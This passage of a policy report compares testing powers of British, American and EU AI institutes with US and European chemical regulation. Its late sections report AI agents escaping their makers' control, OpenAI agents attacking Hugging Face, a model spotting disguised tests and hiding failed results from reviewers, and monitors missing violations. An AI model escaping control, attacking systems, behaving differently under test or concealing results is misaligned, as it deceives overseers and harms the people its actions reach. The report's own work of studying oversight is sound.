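| June 2025 | US statement creating CAISI | "economic and national security" | Comparing rivals' AI, finding backdoors, opposing foreign regulation | Autonomous abilities no longer listed |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | "global technological dominance" | Tests of Chinese censorship, research on control, guidance for agencies | None |
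| September 2026 | US "Super Intelligence" order | A new era of AI | None | None |
| January 2024 | EU decision creating the AI Office | Trustworthy AI and innovation | Enforcement and promotion together | None |
| May 2025 | Japan's AI promotion law | Research, development and use | None for the institute | None |
| June 2025 | Canadian minister's speech | Economic benefit | None | None |
| November 2025 | India's AI governance guidelines | "Innovation over Restraint" | Research on risks, testing | None |
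| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Development and trust | A legal basis for the existing work | None |

### What the new frames cost and what they bought

Writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, Paulo Carvao (2025) sees the American renaming as a turn from reducing long-term risks to speed and competition, and argues that "when it comes to governing AI, language is never neutral." The American record partly supports this. Between January and June 2025, the institute's mandate lost fairness and content labelling and gained a duty to oppose foreign rules. But NIST made the first of those cuts in March, when the institute still had "safety" in its name, so the new administration's priorities preceded the new name.

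Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had a different worry about the British change. She feared that officials would carry out superficial checks in the name of security, and that frontier models would reach the armed forces before they were ready. Khlaaf (2025) wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. She had some reason for concern, because the government had used the press release she was responding to to announce both the institute's security role and an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The Sovereign AI unit had made that agreement, so different staff did the two jobs, but they answered to the same minister.

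Supporters of the institutes saw the same changes as a rescue. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said the core mission had continued under another name because it had support from both parties. The government had just cancelled the order behind the institute's original tasks and could easily have closed the institute. Instead, it kept the tests for cyber and biological risks, and a month later it added research on controlling AI for defence reasons.

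Nobody can know whether the institute would have kept the same tests under its old name. The plan reported in late May suggests it might have, since officials were then still willing to put "safety" in the title as long as "leadership" came with it. Framing its work around security probably mattered more than the name, because the institute had already done security work under Biden and had partners in the defence and intelligence agencies who could speak up for it.

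The protection covers some risks better than others. A government worried about foreign rivals has reason to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, and to study how to control models its armed forces might use. That worry gives it no reason to study discrimination in hiring, and if it is also telling other countries to buy American, it has an incentive not to look too hard for faults in a domestic company's best model. By 2025 the British Treasury and security services could both see a use for the country's institute, but neither needed it to resume testing for bias.

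## What happened when chemical testing rules had to weigh cost and innovation

In 1976, the US Congress passed the *Toxic Substances Control Act*, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its first general power over industrial chemicals but required it not to hold back innovation without good reason. Thirty years later, the European Union adopted REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, and named competitiveness and innovation among its aims. In its first three decades under the American law, EPA required tests on about 200 chemicals. In REACH's first eleven years, companies registered data on more than 20,000. Both laws contain pro-growth language, so the difference probably comes from their detailed rules.

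### The 1976 Act clause by clause

Congress opened the Act with three policies: manufacturers should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals, EPA should have enough authority to deal with unreasonable risks, and EPA should use that authority so as "not to impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation", while still meeting the Act's "primary purpose" of preventing unreasonable risk. The working sections of the Act required much less of manufacturers than these policies suggested.

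Chemicals already in commerce needed no approval. Congress told EPA to list them in an inventory and defined a new chemical as one not on it. Companies could keep making anything on the inventory without testing it, even if no one knew much about its effects.

A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days before making it and hand over any test data it already had. It usually didn't have to run new tests. If EPA did nothing, the company could go ahead. To hold up a chemical for lack of information, EPA also had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and cause substantial exposure. If the company then filed objections, EPA's order didn't take effect, and EPA had to ask a court for an injunction.

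The rule for demanding tests was circular because EPA needed some evidence of a chemical's risk before it could require tests of that risk. It had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data couldn't settle the question, and that testing was necessary. Congress also let EPA require tests based on high production and substantial exposure instead of a suspected danger. But EPA still had to prove the exposure, often with information that only the manufacturers had, and then write a formal regulation for each chemical or group of chemicals.

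If EPA did establish an unreasonable risk, it had to control it "using the least burdensome requirements". Congress listed seven kinds of control, from a ban down to giving notice of the danger and replacing or buying back the product. EPA also had to consider a chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes, and the effects of its rule on the economy, small business and technological innovation. Senator Howard Cannon, who sponsored the "least burdensome" wording, argued that EPA shouldn't be allowed to impose a control when a lighter one would work. That principle seems reasonable, but EPA ran into trouble when it had to prove that no lighter control would work.

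### The asbestos ban

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat, causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases when people inhale it. EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that no level of exposure was safe. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

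Asbestos companies and others sued. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. The court accepted that EPA could use the Act against a danger spread across many industries, and it did not overturn the agency's judgement about the toxicity of different asbestos fibres. It objected mainly that EPA had compared only two situations, the existing rules and a complete ban.

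The judges reasoned that because Congress had listed the seven controls in order of burden, EPA should have started with the lightest and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. EPA had dismissed warning labels and stricter workplace rules without doing so because neither would eliminate the risk, but the judges said Congress hadn't asked for zero risk. EPA also had to make its case product by product, so a chemical with ten uses and seven possible controls could require up to seventy comparisons.

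The judges then objected to the cost per life saved. By EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. For asbestos shingles, the cost per life was as high as $106 million. These very high figures come from the weakest parts of the ban. Across the whole ban, the cost was roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, and brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit.

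EPA also weakened its case by counting only the lives saved up to 2000. A worker who was 20 when the court ruled would still have been at risk decades later. EPA mentioned these later benefits, but the judges refused to let it use benefits it had not estimated to justify a known cost.

The judges' strongest criticism concerned substitutes for asbestos. Engineers commissioned by EPA had warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, so a ban could have caused road deaths. EPA also conceded that making plastic pipe exposed workers to a carcinogen. "A death is a death", the judges wrote, whichever product causes it. They expected EPA to respond when someone produced credible evidence against a substitute, but not to test every substitute itself. They also faulted EPA for introducing new exposure estimates after its hearings had closed. Those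 estimates raised the expected number of lives saved by more than a third.

The ban survived only for new uses and for products that companies had already stopped making, importing or processing by July 1989. The judges sent the rest back to EPA and hinted that a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars might stand if EPA first considered the alternatives. EPA could have tried again with a narrower rule, but it gave up. According to Rothschild (2024), the Act was long considered "a dead letter", and that damage came partly from the ruling and partly from EPA's decision.

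The judges based their decision on the clauses that set out what EPA had to prove, not on the general instruction to avoid impeding innovation.

### What the Act produced in thirty years

The figures below come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. They appear in its report *Chemical Regulation* (2005) and in congressional testimony by one of its directors, Stephenson (2009), also titled *Chemical Regulation*.

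| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Chemicals already in commerce when EPA began reviews in 1979 | About 62,000 |
| Chemicals on the inventory in 2009 | Over 83,000 |
| New chemicals entering commerce each year | About 700 |
| New-chemical notices that included health or safety test data | About 15% |
| Chemicals for which EPA had required tests | About 200 |
| Existing chemicals or groups of chemicals that EPA had restricted | 5 |

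EPA had required tests for about one in 300 of the chemicals it started with. Its officials told GAO that a test rule took between two and ten years to finish. The five restrictions include asbestos, even though the court had removed most of that rule. EPA completed no restrictions between the 1991 ruling and the 2009 testimony.

These numbers don't measure how many dangerous chemicals EPA missed. Many of the 83,000 are probably harmless in normal use, and other laws cover pollution, workplaces and consumer products. EPA also screened new chemicals by comparing their molecular structures with those of tested chemicals. It believed this method raised more false alarms than false reassurances, although the auditors pointed out that it depended on finding a similar enough chemical. EPA didn't check most of the old chemicals.

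EPA officials also found that the costs of a restriction were usually easier to document than the risks or the benefits. Biber's argument about measurable goals applies more strongly here, because the law required EPA to weigh the costs against the risks and benefits, and a court would review its analysis.

In 1998 EPA turned to voluntary testing and asked companies for basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. Most cooperated, which gave EPA far more data than its legal powers had. But as of 2009 nobody had volunteered data on more than 200 of the chemicals. EPA couldn't tell whether these were harmless chemicals that companies hadn't bothered with or ones they preferred not to test.

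There were good reasons not to require full testing of every new chemical. A test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and about half of the new chemicals that companies told EPA about never reached the market. If all of them had needed full tests before production, companies would have wasted a lot of money and probably tried fewer ideas. The auditors suggested linking the tests to production volume, so that a company would pay for expensive ones only when it sold enough to afford them. That would have protected innovation without making EPA prove that it needed the data.

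### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote much of the Act in June 2016 through a law named after the late senator Frank Lautenberg. EPA can now require tests by order, or by agreement with a company, without writing a regulation first. When it needs test results to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, it doesn't have to first find that the chemical may be dangerous.

EPA must also decide whether each new chemical is safe before production starts. Under the 1976 Act, EPA could act on missing information only if it also found a possible risk or substantial exposure. Congress later made either ground sufficient, so EPA can restrict a chemical solely because information is missing, until the company supplies more.

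EPA must evaluate existing chemicals and restrict any that present an unreasonable risk. It judges the risk without considering costs, and the "least burdensome" test is gone. EPA still considers costs when choosing between controls, but the controls must remove the unreasonable risk. Congress kept the 1976 instruction on innovation word for word.

The chemical industry helped to write the reform. In *Third Anniversary of the 2016 Amendments to TSCA* (2019), the American Chemistry Council, its main trade body, described years of negotiations that also involved environmental, health and labour groups. Companies wanted uniform national rules because states had begun to regulate chemicals themselves while EPA was inactive. California, for example, had limited formaldehyde in pressed wood and phthalates, which make plastic flexible, in children's toys. The 2016 law restricts what states can do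 about a chemical once EPA has dealt with it. A working federal regulator could also reassure customers who had stopped trusting the old system. Companies thus accepted a heavier duty to provide evidence partly because the reform would help them sell their products nationwide.

The new process was slow to produce results. In 2024 EPA completed five restrictions under it, as many as in the Act's first three decades. One came 33 years after the Fifth Circuit's ruling and banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies were still importing. In May 2026 EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane, used to make vinyl chloride, presents an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 of its uses. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) notes that EPA made this finding without considering costs, so the 2016 standard was still in use under Trump.

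### Pressure to loosen it again

The Trump administration has started to narrow how EPA applies the law. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that in May 2025 EPA told the Fifth Circuit it would no longer defend two of its legal positions in a case about methylene chloride, a solvent it had banned for most uses a year earlier. This was the first court case about a restriction made under the 2016 process. The court ruled later, and in November 2026 Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) listed the decision among the topics for an industry meeting.

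That December the same court paused a case about perchloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, so that EPA could revise its rule, including the limit on workers' exposure (Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025)). EPA has also proposed changing how it evaluates chemicals. Under Biden it assessed a chemical as a whole, but under the proposal it could leave out particular uses, and exposures that it considers unlikely to cause unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). EPA would have no reason to ask for evidence about a use it leaves out.

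Courts don't always push EPA towards lighter rules. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that another federal appeals court sent back EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the agency lacked substantial evidence for *not* regulating some kinds of exposure. The same evidence standard helped asbestos companies in 1991.

Republicans in Congress are again emphasizing growth. A Senate committee argued in early 2026 that slow reviews of new chemicals were "hindering America's economic competitiveness", as quoted in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Reviews do often run late, and a company can't sell a safer replacement for an old chemical while it waits. At the committee's March hearing, Democrats argued that EPA's lack of staff would hamper any overhaul Congress passed, according to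 Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Deride 'Burdensome' EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026). If EPA stays short of staff, a looser legal test might speed up reviews mainly by making them less thorough.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) contains the most detailed proposals. Several consist of only a few words:

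- EPA would need to find both missing information and a probable risk or substantial exposure before issuing an order on a new chemical. The "or" of 2016 would become an "and" again.
- For a suspected risk to count, it would have to be "more likely than not", instead of merely possible.
- To require tests because of exposure, EPA would have to show that a chemical reaches both people and the environment in substantial amounts. Either is enough now.
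- EPA would reduce an unreasonable risk only as far as "reasonably feasible", where it must now remove it.
- If another member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had approved a chemical for a use, EPA would start from the presumption that the use was safe.

The draft doesn't change the instruction on innovation. Its authors evidently expect the rules on evidence to make more difference. If missing information no longer holds a chemical back, a company that tests carefully gains less of an advantage over a competitor that doesn't, which is an odd result for a bill meant to help companies develop new products.

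Congress had a chance to reconsider the law in 2026 because EPA's power to charge companies fees was due to expire in September. But in March, senators from both parties said the Senate proposal needed more work, according to E&E News' *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering*. By August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates were urging senators not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). In November, Bergeson & Campbell still described legislation as only a prospect.

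### Europe's REACH regulation

In the first article of REACH, European legislators paired a high level of protection for health and the environment with free trade in chemicals and "enhancing competitiveness and innovation". Under the heading "No data, no market", they barred companies from making or selling a tonne or more of a chemical a year in the EU without registering it. Companies must submit information on the chemical's properties and effects, with more required at higher volumes. Regulators can ask for further tests.

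The rules also covered older chemicals, but companies could keep selling them while registering the most heavily used by 2010 and the rest in stages until 2018. For substances of very high concern, such as many carcinogens, companies need permission for each use. They usually have to show that they can control the risk adequately. If they can't, they must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

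Industry and governments fought hard over these duties. The European Commission proposed the approach in 2001 and published a draft for comment in May 2003. Chemical companies warned of heavy job losses. That September, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, wrote jointly to the Commission's president to warn that the plan threatened European competitiveness. The Bush administration also lobbied against it, working with American chemical companies.

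The Commission's formal proposal in October 2003 was lighter. It exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules that plastics are made of, from registration and dropped the safety report for chemicals made in amounts below ten tonnes a year. In the negotiations that followed, national governments and the European Parliament cut the tests for many older chemicals in that range. They also let companies keep using some substances of very high concern if the risks were adequately controlled, even where a safer alternative existed.

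Concerns about competitiveness influenced REACH a good deal and left regulators knowing much less about polymers and low-volume chemicals. These concerns mostly reduced how much evidence companies had to produce, and companies remained responsible for producing it except where exemptions applied.

The same argument has affected attempts to revise REACH. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission planned to ask for more data on low-volume chemicals and to register some polymers, which would have reversed two of the concessions. It then postponed the revision several times. By 2025 it was presenting the revision as a way to simplify the rules and help industry compete. It planned to publish a proposal by the end of that year but did not.

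### Who has to produce the evidence

The table compares what happens under each set of rules when regulators know little about a chemical.

| Rules | Old chemical, little data | New chemical, little data | Who has to justify a restriction, or continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 1976 | Stays on sale; EPA must make findings and write a rule to get tests | Company can start after 90 days unless EPA intervenes | EPA, which must also rule out lighter controls |
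| US Act since 2016 | Stays on sale; EPA can order tests it needs for an evaluation | Production waits for EPA, which must restrict it | EPA, which ignores cost when judging the risk |
| House draft, 2026 | Stays on sale; EPA must first show that existing information falls short | Production waits for EPA, but missing data alone wouldn't justify an order | EPA, which can reduce risk only as far as feasible |
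| REACH | Company must register data by a deadline to keep selling | Company must register data before sale | Regulators for most chemicals; companies for those of very high concern |

General growth wording seems to have had little effect by itself. The American instruction on innovation has stayed the same since 1976, and EPA worked under it both when it restricted almost nothing and when it completed five restrictions in a year. The statement that manufacturers should develop the data is just as old, and for forty years it did little to make them do so. The rules on evidence made the difference. When Congress put concern for industry into those rules, EPA had to spend years proving that it needed a test or that no lighter control would work. European legislators wrote the same concern into volume thresholds and deadlines, and still got data on thousands of chemicals.

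The comparison has weaknesses, though. REACH came later, and its drafters knew what had gone wrong in America; Applegate writes in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* that the law draws heavily on three decades of American experience. They may have put the burden of proof on companies because European politicians already wanted stronger protection. If so, the rules on evidence carried out a political choice that had already been made. The same may be true of the American Act, whose "least burdensome" clause closely fits Moe's account of opponents winning concessions that stop an agency from working well.

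Asbestos is an awkward case for the argument because EPA didn't lack data. It had more than a hundred studies, but it lost because it couldn't justify its choice of control. The EU agreed to ban the remaining uses of asbestos in 1999, eight years before REACH took effect, so the duty to register data can't explain why Europe succeeded where EPA failed. The American Act required the regulator both to produce data about a danger and to prove that a restriction was worth its cost. REACH clearly moved the first burden to companies, but moved the second only for substances of very high concern. For most other chemicals, European authorities still have to make the case for a restriction.

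Registration doesn't prove that a chemical is safe. Companies can reuse old studies or rely on data about similar chemicals, and German authorities later found serious gaps in many of the registration files. The 20,000 chemicals registered in Europe therefore aren't directly comparable with the 200 for which EPA required tests.

Even so, the two systems respond very differently when a regulator is short of staff or a new government loses interest. Under the 1976 Act, delay favoured the company, which kept selling while EPA prepared its case. Under REACH, a company with no data can't legally sell, even if no official has reviewed its chemical. EPA's retreat in 2025 fits this pattern. Without any change in the law, officials could narrow the restrictions that depended on their own evidence and their willingness to defend it in court.

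Most AI safety institutes are in a weaker position than EPA was in 1976, because they can't require tests even after finding a risk. The Commerce Department's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" adds the circular problem that EPA faced, since an institute may need access to a model before it can demonstrate that the model poses a risk.

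## What AI institutes may test, and what they may publish

The British and American AI institutes can't require a developer to hand over a model, but both have asked developers for access and tested some of the world's most capable models before public release. An institute also has to choose what to test, obtain data that only the developer has, publish its findings, and get somebody to act on them.

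The table scores Britain, the United States and the European Union on these five parts of testing authority, as of early December 2026. A 0 means officials can't do it, a 1 means they need the consent of a company or a political superior, a 2 means they can mostly decide for themselves within limits, and a 3 means the law gives them the power.

| Part | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 1: companies volunteer their models | 1: companies volunteer their models | 3: officials can demand access to models on the EU market |
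| Choosing what to test | 2: AISI designs tests within subjects that ministers set | 2: the centre and the National Security Agency design tests within subjects that the White House and Commerce set | 2: officials can test for breaches of the law and for "systemic" risks |
| Demanding data | 1: AISI can ask | 1: officials mostly ask, though a White House task force now says companies must report security incidents | 3: officials can demand documents, and fine companies that refuse |
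| Publishing | 2: AISI publishes regularly | 1: the centre had stopped publishing its model reports by August 2026 | 2: officials can publish but must protect trade secrets |
| Acting on results | 1: companies may fix what AISI finds | 1: companies may fix what testers find, sometimes under White House pressure | 3: officials can restrict or withdraw a model |

The scores leave out how well officials use their powers. The EU's are the strongest on paper, but they are also very new.

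### America's agreements with developers

The US institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the models. No law required either company to take part.

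After the Trump administration renamed the institute, officials renegotiated both agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. In May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, this time for "national security testing". By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes the tests much better. A model that refuses to help with a cyber-attack may still be able to carry one out, and a thief who stole it could remove the refusals. Testers who see only the public version learn how good the safeguards are but have to guess what the model could do without them.

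Soon after a security scare, a government that talked constantly about growth and dominance increased the number of developers with testing agreements from two to five.

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. AISI found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI noted that Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Completing the whole sequence is much harder than finding one flaw, because failure at any step stops the attack.

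British ministers reacted within days. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do work that had needed rare expertise.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it is about defending government computers. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. He wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get access to defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The order doesn't mention Mythos, but the connection is clear, because these measures make sense if a model has just found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities.

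### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

The testing rules are in section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register. Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber tasks and a voluntary framework for developers.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government communications, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft of the order set this period at 90 days. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that defenders of important systems get early access.

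The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. That makes the period more useful to the government than it first appears. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offers a week still complies with the framework. The cut from 90 days is the clearest sign of growth concerns in the order, since three months is a long time for a company to hold back a product while its competitors release theirs.

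Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore can't use the section to require a licence, but Congress could still do so by law.

The framework has some obvious gaps:

- A developer that never asks for a decision may avoid the threshold until its model is already out. This is a milder form of the circular problem in American chemical law.
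- The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't meet it, although the centre can test for biological risks under its own agreements.
- The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the bodies that officials must consult. The order doesn't give the centre any role of its own in designating models.

There is a good reason to keep the cyber benchmarks classified. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models on the questions, and attackers would get a list of useful techniques. But while they are classified, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is in the right place or whether officials apply it evenly, regardless of which companies the president likes.

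The Mythos episode is evidence against the idea that governments that talk about growth test less. Trump opened the same order by boasting that he had slashed "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers, then created a new way for the government to examine their best models. Mythos explains the timing much better than the growth framing does. But the framing probably influenced the testing he set up, which is voluntary, brief and limited to a threat that a hostile user could exploit. Mythos may also have only sped up existing plans, because the centre had been told in 2025 to evaluate national security risks and may have been negotiating some of the May agreements before April.

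### The end of the American reports

The centre was testing models from more companies in 2026, but the public was learning less about the results. In August members of Congress started asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The story gives no official explanation, and the White House didn't answer the reporters' specific questions about the centre.

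Several things could have caused the halt, including turnover in the centre's leadership. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doubling as acting director. More of the centre's work may also have become classified as it moved towards national security. Critics in the story fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry now that staff answer informally to a White House office, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Others told the reporters that being closer to Trump might give the centre more prominence.

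Since the September renaming, the centre has still published the guidance on preparing for incidents and the draft on measuring uplift. These documents are about how to test, but Congress was asking for results. Readers could use the centre's reports on DeepSeek to compare named models and dispute the methods, but they can't do either with a guide.

By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that testing can also benefit companies. A favourable result from a government test may be worth more to a developer than its own assurances, but only if people know about it.

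### A promise between companies and the president

On 29 September 2026 Trump announced the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities after meeting executives including Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai. The announcement followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their makers' control. The companies promised to maintain internal controls that make their technology behave as intended, and to work with outside auditors who would check those controls and make sure that models don't break into other people's systems. Trump called the deal "morally binding".

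TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports no mention of a penalty for breaking the pact. Companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools but didn't name its members. According to ABC News, he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

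Competent outside auditors are better than companies checking themselves. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor, and decides whether to publish the results, controls most of the five parts of testing authority. The accord hardly changes the government's control over any of them.

Ten days later the president's new AI task force went further and said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If officials enforce this, it will be the biggest change to the American row on data since 2024.

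### Britain's access without legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Mythos and lists a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its recent work. Neither rests on a legal power, and the weakness of this arrangement became public in September 2026.

Anthropic didn't give AISI the next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, and announced that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review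 before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this approach standing policy for every new frontier model.

This fits the June order, which gives the US government access to a model before trusted partners get it. The order describes an offer to developers, but a request from the White House is harder to turn down than an ordinary offer. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government has found ways to decide who gets a model, even though the United States may have no licensing system for AI.

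On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain. The win restored an arrangement that Britain had enjoyed for more than two years but had no legal right to.

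Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, but it hasn't done so. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the promise rested in 2024 on abilities that models might one day have, and that Mythos has since made them real. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a parliamentary committee asked ministers in a letter on the UK Parliament website whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements existed for such incidents.

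By the end of November Burnham hadn't announced an AI bill. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will make operators of essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those who cut corners, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He asked AI companies only to be transparent and responsible. Britain is therefore preparing legal duties for organisations that an AI model might attack, while relying on requests to the companies that build the models.

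### The letter of 29 November

AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about AI companies using AI to build their next models. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, where models design better versions of themselves without people. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

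Much of their evidence came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, lists the main figures. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents finish almost half of the research tasks that take several hours. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from internal data that this use of AI was making models improve about twice as fast as before.

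The directors' other concern was that people are losing the ability to check this work. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 of their transcripts, and people read around 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Automated monitors also make mistakes. AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review another model's transcripts, which contained known safety violations. It missed the violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made bad behaviour look justified.

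AISI also found that in 85% of runs GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so the results are harder to trust. Broader legal access would not fix this. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model also hid failed results from reviewers.

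De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They knew of no method that makes a model consistently do what its developers intend, and saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable models. Their uncertainty deserves to be taken seriously, because the company figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes, and a company about to sell shares or recruit staff might have an incentive to report large numbers.

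The directors used a security institute's authority to warn about loss of control, a risk that stayed on AISI's agenda after it was renamed in 2025. They also criticised a named product of a company whose cooperation they need.

Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter, and presented it to a parliamentary committee the next day as the basis for a "Manchester Compact on AI safety", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how developers manage risk, and AI to serve the public good. He still called AI a way to "create good jobs and drive growth". Both institutes moved closer to their heads of government that year, but AISI published its bluntest warning while the other institute stopped publishing its results.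 How much the public hears seems to depend a lot on whether the leader wants it heard, so publication is not well guaranteed in Britain either.

### The EU's legal powers

The European Commission, working through the AI Office, can compel providers of general-purpose models to follow the AI Act's rules. This power began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. An amendment that summer postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

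The Act is strictest about models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The number of training calculations only roughly indicates what a model can do, and a cleverly trained smaller model could be more dangerous. But developers can count the calculations in advance, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold. The NSA's threshold is based directly on ability, so someone has to test a model before applying it.

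The AI Office can demand documents when it has a question about a model. If these don't settle whether the developer is following the law, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for deeper access, including to source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline, and it may hold talks with the developer first. A developer risks a fine if it refuses access, supplies false information or breaks the rules. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

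The EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. EU officials could therefore test a frontier model for large-scale discrimination, which British ministers have told AISI not to examine.

The Act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market, and officials must protect companies' trade secrets and other confidential information, which limits what they can publish. The Office's powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how it will use them against a company that resists.

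### Is goodwill better than compulsion?

People who want a statute for AISI can point to September 2026, when the goodwill it depended on failed, including that of a foreign government. An institute in that position can lose access without having done anything wrong. It also has a reason to be lenient with a company whose next model it hopes to see. When a company withholds a model, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding a problem. EPA had the same difficulty with companies that ignored its voluntary chemical programme.

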